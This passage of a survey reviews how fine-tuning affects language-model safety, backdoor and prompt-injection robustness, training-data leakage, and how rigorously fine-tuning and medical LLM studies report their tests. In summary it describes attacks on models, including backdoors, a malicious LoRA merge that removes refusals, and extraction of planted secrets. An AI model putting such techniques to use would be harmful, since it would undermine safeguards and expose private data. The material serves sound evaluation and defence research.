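A later study from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council, found a more mixed pattern. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled harmful. Each result for a fine-tuned model is from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its task. Science10k and ARC both contain science questions, but only Science10k's answers include reasoning.

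| Tuned on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Task accuracy rose in all 16 combinations. The harmful rate rose in 11 and fell in five, though some of the changes are too small to matter. The two largest increases, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably not real losses of safety. Models tuned on ARC learn to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen models often replied this way to harmful requests too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend detecting incoherent replies by also measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly.

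The choice of benchmark can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B's harmful rate fell well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on BeaverTails-Intent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and training dataset, although the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

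Harmless datasets also differ in their effects on safety. In *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attack success rate for one safety-trained Llama-2-7B model was 11% after tuning on GSM8K, 32% after Alpaca and 52% after Dolly. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless examples by how much they were likely to weaken safety. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made the models less safe, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked made them safer than before.

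The same dataset can have opposite effects on different models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success from 0% to 59.6% in one safety-trained Llama 3 model and to 85.7% in another. The models' other skills declined much less than their safety. By contrast, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%.

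Some of the disagreement comes from the judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and across models, most of the variation came from superficial rewording of the instructions. Testing each request only once also adds error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of requests as safe or unsafe.

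Safety tests can include harmless requests, and a model that answers these has not failed in any useful sense. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the "harmful" requests collected by Chu and colleagues were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often reduces safety, but no one can predict from these studies how much safety will change, or even in which direction, for a new combination of model and data. A developer has to test the model before and after tuning, with the same requests, sampling settings and judge, and read some of the answers.

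Methods that try to preserve safety need the same checks. Before fine-tuning, LoX, proposed by Perin and colleagues, strengthens the weight changes made by safety training. It cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on Dolly from 52% to 7%. SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA weights after fine-tuning to bring them closer to the changes made by safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint with the most accurate LoRA checkpoint in each of 16 combinations. The SafeLoRA checkpoint had a lower harmful rate in 11 and a higher one in five.

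### The lifecycle survey and dependence on the model

Li and colleagues reviewed attacks and defences before, during and after fine-tuning, then tested some of them on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They sort the metrics into six groups: attack effectiveness, task utility, safety and alignment, detection capability, protocols for evaluating defences, and supplementary methods. In their protocol for removing an attack from a tuned model, they measure risk and task performance before and after the defence, because a defence that makes the model useless can look effective if researchers report only attack success.

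Evaluating a detector also takes more than one metric. In one test, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 92.6% usually ranked inputs with a trigger as more suspicious than clean ones. But when Li and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of clean inputs caused false alarms, it caught 1% of the inputs with triggers. Some clean inputs evidently received the highest suspicion scores, which makes the detector nearly useless in practice.

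The main finding is that results depend heavily on the model. An attack that edits weights directly had worked almost perfectly on the older GPT-2, but its success rates on three newer models ranged from 0% to 40%. Additional safety training cut the success rate of another backdoor from 56% to 6% in Qwen-4B-Instruct, but the rate rose from 82% to 88% in Llama-3B-Instruct. That increase amounts to three of the 50 test requests, so the safety training may have had no effect on Llama.

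A third experiment shows why researchers need to test the model before the attack. Li and colleagues merged a malicious LoRA module with a useful one, as might happen when someone downloads a module from a sharing site. They then sent the models 99 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 2.0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

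The attack made Qwen less safe but not Llama, even though Llama's attack success rate was slightly higher. Llama already answered nearly all of these requests before the merge, and it refused slightly more of them afterward. Qwen's accuracy on BoolQ fell by only about one point, so someone who checked only task accuracy would probably have noticed nothing.

The same Llama model had refused 82% of the harmful requests in the Alpaca experiment and 74% in another test. A refusal rate is therefore meaningful only when the set of requests is stated.

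### Accuracy and attack success in cybersecurity questions

*AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models' accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with the success rate of attacks on them. It tested each model in its original form, after LoRA tuning, after quantisation (storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16) and after both. GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks, in sets of 50 or 100 prompts intended to elicit help with cybercrime, and then judged the answers. The paper calls these attacks prompt injection, but its measure is closer to a harmful-compliance rate than to a test of whether models follow planted instructions.

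The table shows averages over the six models. Ranges give the results for two question sets, CyberMetric and CyberBench.

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 52% |
| Quantised | about 67% | 78% |
| Tuned | 97–99% | 76–84% |
| Tuned and quantised | 95–98% | 65–72% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 28 points, but it also raised attack success by 24 to 32 points. Reporting only accuracy would have made the tuned models look like a clear improvement.

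Gungor and colleagues conclude that combining quantisation with fine-tuning makes models more robust, but this is true only relative to models that had undergone just one of the two. Attack success against the combined versions was still 12 to 19 points higher than against the original models.

The averages also don't show how much the models differ. In the CyberMetric results, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the original Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but 75% to 83% of the time against three others. Quantisation raised the rate for Llama from 5% to 80%, while DeepSeek-R1, which had less room to rise because it started at 83%, reached 92%.

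With only 100 prompts, a rate of 50% for one model has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-3.5 also wrote new prompts for each configuration, so the versions did not all face the same attacks. The original models average 46% in the CyberMetric table and 52% overall, although the choice of question set should not affect models before fine-tuning. Small differences between versions are therefore unreliable, but the rise after fine-tuning is large enough to take seriously.

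*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity data lowered its security score against prompt injection from 0.95 to 0.15. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned security classifier had weaknesses that its base model lacked and that its held-out accuracy did not reveal.

Tuning a model for a narrow task may sometimes make it more resistant to prompt injection. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but four to ten times less often on models tuned for a single task. A model that has learned only one task may ignore other instructions. But because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different model, a comparison with the same models before tuning would be better evidence that tuning made the difference.

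### Leakage of training data

A model tuned on private records may reveal them to its users. To measure this, researchers plant artificial secrets in the training data and try to recover them. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They gave the tuned model the text that had preceded each secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its output. The extraction rate at frequency f is

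E(f) = secrets recovered at frequency f / secrets tested at frequency f

The study compared ordinary training with two protective methods: clipping, which limits how much any one example can influence an update, and differentially private training, which also adds random noise to the updates. The table gives the lowest tested frequency at which at least half of the secrets leaked.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
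|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

VaultGemma's developers had used differentially private training from the start, which may explain its resistance.

These thresholds are not safe limits. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recovered 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared only once in the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it recovered 44.8% of the numbers that appeared once and over 94% of those that appeared five times. Noor and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, well below the rates that worked best for plain LoRA in Lee and colleagues' sweeps, so their models may have memorised less than usual.

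Other privacy measures detect memorisation without recovering a secret. A membership test asks whether someone who already has a record can tell that it was in the training data. Exposure, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, ranks the planted secret among a set R of possible secrets by how likely the model finds each one:

exposure = log₂(size of R) − log₂(rank of the secret)

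With 1,024 possible secrets, exposure is 10 if the planted secret ranks first and 1 if it ranks 512th. Neither measure gives the rate at which attackers can extract secrets. Noor and colleagues found that strong signals of memorisation did not necessarily identify the secrets an attacker could recover.

No secrets were recovered from any of the four models when they were trained with clipping and noise, though the loss in task performance varied. The test covered only 80 secrets at the highest frequency, so finding none is still compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 4%. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of training normally covers a single training example, so it is much weaker for a secret that appears in 50 examples.

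## How often papers on fine-tuning methods report these tests

No published review appears to count all five kinds of robustness test in papers on fine-tuning. Between them, existing reviews count how many papers report learning-rate searches, repeated training runs and comparisons between prompts, and one lists the base models in each paper. No comparable counts seem to exist for tests with noisy training data, altered inputs or text from other domains.

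### How reviewers count

How a survey selects papers limits what its counts can show. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report the share of papers on each topic in their survey of robustness. They searched for keywords such as "robustness" and "generalization" and excluded papers that only mentioned robustness. A fine-tuning paper without robustness tests was unlikely to be included, so the shares cannot show how many fine-tuning papers report such tests.

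Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as reporting a test. For example, a rule that requires three learning rates would group a paper that tries two with papers that try only one. The rule must also specify whether one test on one dataset is enough and whether the baseline must be tested in the same way as the new method. Even with a rule, two readers may classify a vague description differently.

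Researchers may also run a test without reporting it. For example, they might try several learning rates in preliminary runs and report only the best one. A review can therefore show which tests papers report, but usually not which tests researchers ran. This difference matters for claims about how researchers generally work. It matters little when judging a single paper, because an unreported test gives the reader no evidence.

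### Learning rates in 64 LoRA papers

Lee and colleagues, whose sweeps showed that the learning rate can determine which LoRA method performs best, also checked whether earlier papers had varied it. They collected 54 published papers, six preprints with more than 40 citations and four recent preprints. Each paper proposes a way to make fine-tuning more accurate or efficient and compares it with plain LoRA. They counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned only if the paper tried at least three values for plain LoRA, and the rank as tuned if it tried at least two.

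By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers (72%) used a fixed learning rate, and only one examined learning rate, batch size and rank together.

| | Several ranks | One rank |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more learning rates | 12 | 6 |
| Fewer than three learning rates | 28 | 18 |

Only two papers varied the batch size. Learning-rate searches do not seem to be getting more common. Among papers published at conferences or in journals, 6 of 21 included one in 2024, 7 of 25 in 2025 and 2 of 7 in 2026.

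"Fixed" is too strong a word for some of the 46 papers. The LoRA-GA paper, for example, tried two learning rates. Lee and colleagues considered only decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time, as Llama does, so they did not count the searches they often found on RoBERTa, an older model of another type. This rule is reasonable because a learning rate that suits one model can lower another's score by several points, but it means that some of the 46 papers did contain a search.

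The rule is also lenient because it counts a paper even if it ran a learning-rate search on only one combination of model and task. Many of the papers with a search published only the best result, so readers cannot tell whether the range searched included the best learning rate for each method.

Lee and colleagues name BoFT and HRA among the papers they excluded for lacking experiments on decoder-only models, but both appear in their list of included papers with Llama-2-7B. Both used a fixed learning rate, so removing them would lower the result only from 72% to 71%.

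### Base models in the same papers

Lee and colleagues list the decoder-only models in each paper but did not count tests on other base models. Their list allows a rough count, which treats all generations of Llama as one family.

| Decoder-only models in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| One | 23 |
| Several from one family | 13 |
| Two or more families | 28 |

More than half of the papers (36 of 64) report no results from a second family of decoder-only models. Seven papers use three or more families.

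The 28 papers with two or more families did not necessarily repeat any comparison on a second base model. A paper might test a method on GPT-2 for one task and on Llama for another. However, the list omits older types of model such as RoBERTa, so some of the 36 papers may have tested the method on another family.

Only nine of the 64 papers used more than one model family and also tuned the learning rate for plain LoRA, and some of these may have tuned it on only one of their models. Eighteen papers used a single decoder-only model with a fixed learning rate.

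### Four controls in 64 PEFT papers

Li and colleagues reviewed the literature for their comparison of forgetting in PEFT methods. They started from the 71 entries in a release of Hugging Face's PEFT software library, identified 70 corresponding papers and found 64 with a suitable comparison. (Both reviews cover 64 papers by coincidence.) The library includes methods for images as well as text.

For each paper, they looked at the comparison between the proposed method and its main baseline. They recorded whether the paper documented four controls for both methods:

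- Repeated training means at least two independent training runs per method, with a measure of spread that reflects differences between those runs.
- Learning-rate selection means trying at least three rates per method and choosing separately for each method by a stated validation criterion.
- Learning-rate candidates are the values or the range that the researchers searched.
- Comparable conditions mean the same starting checkpoint and data, a similar amount of training, and a suitable match in the trained parts of the model and the number of trainable parameters.

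Li and colleagues counted a paper as documenting a control if at least one of its main comparisons met the definition. They counted it as lacking the control only if there was evidence that every main comparison failed to meet the definition. They classified all other papers as unclear, including those that didn't give enough information to tell.

The last column below gives the range of possible shares of papers that had the control, from the share if none of the unclear papers had it to the share if all of them did.

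| Control | Documented | Lacking | Unclear | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | 9 | 5 | 50 | 14–92% |
| Learning-rate selection | 7 | 4 | 53 | 11–94% |
| Learning-rate candidates | 13 | 0 | 51 | 20–100% |
| Comparable conditions | 25 | 10 | 29 | 39–84% |

Most papers in the review give readers too little information to find out whether researchers repeated training or searched for a learning rate. The review's ranges are so wide that they are almost no help in estimating how often researchers do either. No comparison in any of the 64 papers documented all four controls.

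In at least one main comparison, 63 papers used the same checkpoint for both methods and 62 used the same data. The count for comparable conditions is only 25 because it also requires the amount of training, the trained parts of the model and the number of trainable parameters to be comparable. Some mismatches are legitimate. For example, a paper may set out to show that a method can match LoRA's accuracy with a tenth of the trainable parameters.

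Stricter definitions lower some counts more than others. All nine papers with repeated training would still qualify if the rule required three runs, and seven would qualify if they also had to state what varied between runs. For learning-rate selection, the count falls from seven to four after excluding papers that report scores on the same data used to choose the rate, or that do not identify the data used. The final scores in those three papers may be partly due to luck.

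Li and colleagues compared two AI-assisted reviews of the sources and went back to the papers where the reviews disagreed. They acknowledge that this procedure misses any error that both reviews made, and that for 16 papers they could not establish whether they had covered every main comparison. They also acknowledge that their sample does not represent all PEFT research, because the software library contains only methods that somebody thought worth adding.

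The two reviews use different criteria for learning rates, which may explain why Lee and colleagues credit 18 papers with tuning and Li and colleagues credit only seven with selection. A paper that shows results at three learning rates without stating how it chose between them would count in the first review but not in the second. Among 40 papers that compare a method with plain LoRA on decoder-only models, the second review finds only two with documented selection. The reviews also treat vague papers differently. Lee and colleagues had to enter a yes or a no for each setting, and they acknowledge that incomplete descriptions made this difficult. Their figure of 46 is therefore best read as the number of papers in which they found no qualifying search.

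Public benchmarks do not make up for the missing tests. Li and colleagues note that Hugging Face's own benchmarks of PEFT methods, which cover mathematics and image generation, use one training seed and, for most methods, one learning rate.

### Two counts from 2022

Two reviews from before the current generation of models examined research on language processing more broadly. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a leading conference in the field. They wanted to know how many went beyond "square one", their term for the standard experiment of training a common type of model on English data to maximise accuracy or a similar score.

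They found that 69.4% of the papers evaluated only on English and 38.8% used only accuracy or F1. They also recorded how many papers contributed to efficiency (17.8%), multilinguality (13.9%), interpretability (11.7%) and fairness (6.3%). Of all the papers, 56.6% addressed none of these four dimensions and 6.1% addressed more than one.

Robustness was not one of the four dimensions, so these figures do not count robustness tests. The 38.8% would include a paper that measured accuracy on ten unfamiliar datasets but not a translation paper that measured only BLEU on one dataset, although the translation paper tested less. The share also depends heavily on the task. It was 91.7% for information extraction, where F1 is the usual measure, and 15.5% for translation and multilingual work. The review records how narrow evaluation was in 2021, but many of the papers did not concern fine-tuning methods.

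The other review, *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), examines how papers use random seeds. Bethard searched an online archive of language-processing papers for "random seed" and "neural network". The search displayed at most 100 results, and 85 of them were relevant papers from 2015 to 2021. Bethard read all 85 and classified each by its main use of seeds.

| Use of seeds | Papers |
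|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 |
| Combining several models | 13 |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 |
| One fixed seed | 24 |
| Comparing methods over several seeds | 24 |

Bethard called the last two uses risky, which is the source of the often-repeated result that more than half of the papers misuse seeds. Zhou and colleagues cite this result as a sign of "potential misuse". But results from one fixed seed don't show any chance variation, while a comparison over several seeds is close to what Li and colleagues count as good practice. Bethard objects to the comparison because it varies only the seed, although the learning rate and other settings can matter as much. That is a fair criticism of claims about a method in general, but readers still learn more from such a comparison than from a single run.

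Of the 85 papers, 24 (28%) used one fixed seed, which is the more relevant figure for how many papers repeat their training. The true share was probably higher, because the search could only find papers that mention a random seed, and Bethard suspects that papers that don't mention one usually relied on a single seed.

### Reworded instructions

*State of What Art?* (2024) observed that researchers usually evaluate language models with a single instruction template. The closest thing to a count comes from software engineering. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2025 that used generative models to automate programming work.

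Korn and colleagues first screened the papers with three language models and kept a paper for further reading if any of the three selected it. This method found 98% of the relevant papers in a set the researchers had screened by hand. Six researchers then extracted the data. They practised on overlapping sets of ten papers each, discussed their disagreements and divided the remaining papers between them. Two of them rechecked a small random sample of the others' work. Most papers therefore had only one human reader, although the practice should have removed the worst misunderstandings.

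The review found that 44% of the papers (126) described different prompts and gave results for each. Only 23% (67) mentioned prompting as a possible threat to their conclusions.

The 44% is probably well above the share of papers that tested robustness to rewording, because it includes any comparison of prompts. A paper might compare prompts with and without worked examples to find which works better, not to measure stability. The review was also not limited to fine-tuned models, so it gives only a rough idea of the share among fine-tuning papers.

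Poor documentation can prevent other researchers from running the missing test themselves. Korn and colleagues found that about 70% of the papers reported the exact wording of at least some prompts, but only 16% reported the exact version of the model. Researchers who wanted to test new wordings on the same model would often not know which version to use.

### What the tests would cost

Researchers often cite limited computing resources to explain why they ran few tests. Zhou and colleagues gave this reason for using only five seeds in their study of seeds. *PEFT-Bench* criticises other papers for measuring only accuracy or the number of trainable parameters, and for copying baseline results from earlier papers without rerunning them. Yet its comparison uses one base model, chosen partly to fit the available hardware, and a default learning rate of 0.00005 for all seven methods.

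The cost is easy to calculate. With M base models, R learning rates and K seeds, training every combination takes

full grid = M × R × K

Three base models, five learning rates and three seeds make 45 runs per method for one dataset. A cheaper plan tries all five rates with one seed, then repeats only the best rate with the other two seeds:

two-stage plan = M × (R + K − 1)

This takes 3 × 7 = 21 runs, less than half as many as the full grid. The baseline needs the same number of runs, so comparing two methods takes 90 runs with the full grid and 42 with the two-stage plan.

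In the plan with fewer runs, the run that wins the first stage may have won by luck. If all five learning rates are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is σ, the best of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the mean. Including it in the average of three runs raises that average by about 0.39σ. This is 0.2 points when σ is 0.5, but 1.7 points when σ is 4.4, as in the Greek reasoning experiment. Researchers can avoid the bias by repeating the best learning rate with three new seeds, which brings the total to 24 runs per method. Using the same plan for the baseline also helps, because luck then raises both methods' scores by similar amounts.

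Whether a few dozen runs are practical depends on the model. Lee and colleagues ran all their experiments on machines with four graphics cards. Their main comparison, on the small Qwen3-0.6B, took 390 runs, but they trained the much larger Llama models only once per setting. Li and colleagues argue that repeated runs and learning-rate searches should be standard for supervised PEFT on modest datasets, where the compute needed is often manageable. They accept that reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, but point to DataFlex-RL, which trained 13 configurations with 12 seeds each. The study found no statistically reliable gains from the data-selection policies it tested.

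Broad benchmarks have a better excuse for not repeating every run, because of the computing required. PEFT-Bench covers seven methods and 27 datasets, or 189 combinations. Training each combination 21 times would take 3,969 runs, and the full grid would take 8,505. Such a benchmark could instead repeat runs on a few representative datasets and report the spread for those. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated fine-tuning for safety tests, but advise weighing rigour against the computing required and the environmental impact.

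Several robustness tests need no further training at all.

| Test | Extra training for a model that is already tuned |
|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | None |
| Altered inputs | None |
| Text from another domain | None for the transfer drop, at least one run per domain for the target drop |
| Noisy or scarce training data | At least one run per altered dataset |
| Another seed or learning rate | One run for each |
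| Another base model | A new learning-rate search and repeated runs |

If the two-stage plan leaves three final models for each of three base models, testing all nine on ten wordings takes 90 evaluations and no training. Writing the wordings also takes little work. For *State of What Art?*, a language model produced about 5,000 paraphrases of instructions from two benchmarks, and human annotators accepted 90% of the paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% for the other. At those rates, a researcher who wants ten usable wordings needs to generate and read about 12.

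*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) combines these tests. It used three sizes of Qwen3, with additional checks on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested the tuned models on ten paraphrased instructions. For Qwen3-8B, it compared different training instructions using three seeds. The differences went in the same direction with each seed, but the paper warns that three seeds are too few to draw strong conclusions about variation between training runs.

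Limited compute also does not explain how researchers use the runs they have. In the review by Lee and colleagues, 28 papers compared several ranks for plain LoRA without a qualifying search over learning rates. Testing two ranks takes fewer runs than testing three learning rates, which may partly explain this. But researchers who test four ranks at one learning rate could use the same number of runs to test two ranks at two learning rates and learn whether the learning rate affects the result.

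Computing requirements also can't explain why so many papers are unclear. A researcher who has already run a search can report the learning rates, the number of seeds per method and the data used for selection in a sentence or two. Page limits are an unlikely explanation too, because Li and colleagues also read the appendices and available supplements.

Weak incentives may be partly responsible. Ruder and colleagues found that only one of the eight best-paper winners at ACL 2021 addressed more than one of their four dimensions, so broader evaluation did not seem to be necessary for a prize. Korn and colleagues surveyed 105 members of the committees that select papers for the three software engineering conferences. The members expected more information than papers usually provided, especially about model versions, the reasons for choosing a prompt and threats to the conclusions. Yet committees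 at those conferences had accepted all 286 papers in the review.

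## How often medical studies report more than accuracy

Medicine has better counts of what researchers test than most other applied fields. Medical researchers have long done systematic reviews, in which they search named databases, apply fixed rules about which studies to include, and record the same details from each one. They also use formal tools to rate a study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or analysis have distorted the results.

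Most of these reviews cover language models in general, and few of those models had been fine-tuned. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (2024) covers 142 evaluations of about 220 models, counting repeats, of which three were fine-tuned. The general reviews therefore show what medical researchers tend to measure, but are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning papers.

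### Accuracy, robustness and calibration in 519 studies

Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies of language models in general, published between January 2022 and February 2024. They recorded which of seven dimensions each study measured. Accuracy was the most common, measured in 95.4% of the studies. Fairness, bias or toxicity was measured in 15.8%, robustness in 14.8%, and calibration or uncertainty in 1.2% (about six studies).

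GPT-4 and at least one human reviewer labelled each study from its title and abstract. The reviewers checked the methods section only when the labels disagreed, so they could have missed robustness tests not mentioned in the abstract, and the true share may be higher than 14.8%.

Later papers sometimes misquote these figures. Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, write that 95.4% of the studies "focused exclusively on accuracy metrics". That cannot be right, because 15.8% of the studies measured fairness. The 95.4% includes studies that measured other dimensions as well as accuracy.

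Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |stated confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a model answers 300 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 200 of its answers, of which 160 (80%) are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The calibration error is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or 6.7 points. A doctor who trusts the 90% answers without checking them would expect 20 errors and get 40. The model's overall accuracy of 73% doesn't show this difference. Fine-tuning can change calibration without changing accuracy much, as in the earlier experiment with wrong labels on the Laya model.

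In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same seven dimensions to 187 eye care studies and added an eighth for readability and usability. Their review also covers language models in general, and only 22 studies tested a model that their own researchers had fine-tuned, connected to a document search or built into a larger system. Again, nearly all the studies measured accuracy (94.1%) and few measured calibration (2.7%). While 63% measured at least two dimensions, only 8% measured four or more.

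Their definition of robustness includes stable performance when questions contain typing errors or are paraphrased, and consistent answers when the same question is repeated. A study could therefore count as testing robustness just by asking a chatbot each question twice. But *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that most asked each question only once.

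### What counted as robustness in 247 studies

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted the measures used in 247 studies into domains based on Japanese government guidelines for AI in business. It too covered language models in general. The table lists six of the domains, with examples of the terms or measures that counted towards each.

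| Domain | Studies | Share | Terms or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 143 | 57.9% | Accuracy, F1, area under the curve |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | 93 | 37.7% | Bias, fair, acceptability, concise, comprehensive |
| Robustness | 17 | 6.9% | Robust, consistency, coherence, redundancy |
| Explainability | 15 | 6.1% | Readability, transparency, clarity |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.8% | Privacy |
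| Security | 0 | 0% | Security |

The true share of studies with a robustness test could be lower or higher than the reported 6.9%. A study could count toward that figure by measuring coherence or redundancy, which are qualities of a single text, without changing any test condition. But if researchers reworded their questions and reported accuracy for each wording, the result would probably count as accuracy instead.

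The fairness figure has a similar problem, because a doctor's rating of how comprehensive an answer is counts towards fairness. This may be why the share is more than twice the 15.8% found by Bedi and colleagues, who treated comprehensiveness as a separate dimension.

The AI model GPT-5 mini did the sorting, and nobody compared its choices with an independent human coding. Matsuoka and colleagues instead ran an automated check, which found that 98.9% of 3,646 extracted values were in the domain implied by the type of measure. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that it was right, because a rule that always put "comprehensive" under fairness would also pass the check perfectly.

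The shares also depend on the denominator. The reviewers counted a study towards a domain only if it reported a usable number there. Of the 247 studies, 36 had no usable number in any domain, although having one was a condition for inclusion. Dividing by the other 211 studies raises the share for accuracy to 67.8% and the share for robustness to 8.1%.

The review appeared in August 2026, but its search dates from 15 January 2025. Of the 761 papers left before the final exclusions, 557 were from 2024. The figures therefore describe research on models that newer ones have replaced, and testing practices may have changed.

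Researchers had tested medical models for security, although Matsuoka and colleagues counted no such studies. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies from 2024 that used adversarial prompts against medical models. All three were on arXiv, one of the databases that Matsuoka and colleagues searched, so their search terms, inclusion rules or sorting must have left such tests out of the security count.

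### Risk of bias in studies of adapted models

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about fine-tuning. It includes 35 studies from a search up to May 2026, all of models adapted for clinical use. Seven used fine-tuning as their main method. Seventeen used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and 11 combined several methods.

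The reviewers rated each study with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It covers the choice of participants and data, the handling of the model's inputs, the definition of the outcome and the analysis. They rated 25 studies at high risk of bias, nine at unclear risk and one at low risk. The main reasons for the high-risk ratings were limited external validation, inadequate checks of calibration and incomplete reporting.

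A high rating means the reported performance may be misleading, not that the model is bad. The tool may also fit some of these studies poorly, because 22 of the 35 were computer benchmarks, and many benchmarks have no real patients to select. Only seven studies relied mainly on fine-tuning, so the ratings are weak evidence about fine-tuning.

Ratings also depend on the tool and the people using it. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of language models in general, used an earlier version of PROBAST and rated 20 of 30 studies at high risk. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (2025), which includes fine-tuned models, used a different tool, ROBINS-I, and rated none of 24 studies at high risk. Its raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect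 agreement). Because the two reviews used different tools and raters, their ratings can't show whether the cancer studies were better.

### External validation

Patel and colleagues report that "only a minority" of their 35 studies tested the model on data from an outside source, without giving a number in the main text.

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024, of which 23 mentioned fine-tuning. All 30 tested their models on data from the same source as the training data, but only two (7%) reported external validation. With so few studies, the estimate is rough (95% interval about 2% to 21%), but external validation was clearly uncommon.

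Both of those studies used only automated scores for the external test, and such scores can miss a wrong dose or an omitted diagnosis. Of the 30 studies, six analysed the models' failures and one analysed risks to patient safety.

A shortage of data does not fully explain why external validation was rare. Half of the studies used MIMIC, an open collection of American hospital records, and eight used an open collection of chest X-ray reports from Indiana University. Researchers who tune a model to summarise X-ray reports from one collection could often test it on the other without further training.

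One system reviewed by Patel and colleagues used a LoRA-tuned model, ChatGLM-6B, to separate strokes from other emergencies. Its accuracy was 99.0% on internal cases but 95.5% and 79.1% on two outside groups of patients, so the error rate in the second group was about 21 times the internal rate. Patel and colleagues write in their abstract that hybrid systems achieved external accuracies above 90% in stroke triage, but on this task the system did so in only one of the two outside groups.

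A model's results can mean something different at a new hospital even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. Its accuracy is 90% no matter how common the disease is. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
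| Correct alarms | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 32% |

At hospital B, two out of three alarms would be false. If the model had learned at hospital A to assign a 69% probability to each alarm, it would be poorly calibrated at hospital B. A study should therefore report calibration and how common the disease is at each outside site, as well as accuracy.

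### Whether robustness tests resemble clinical practice

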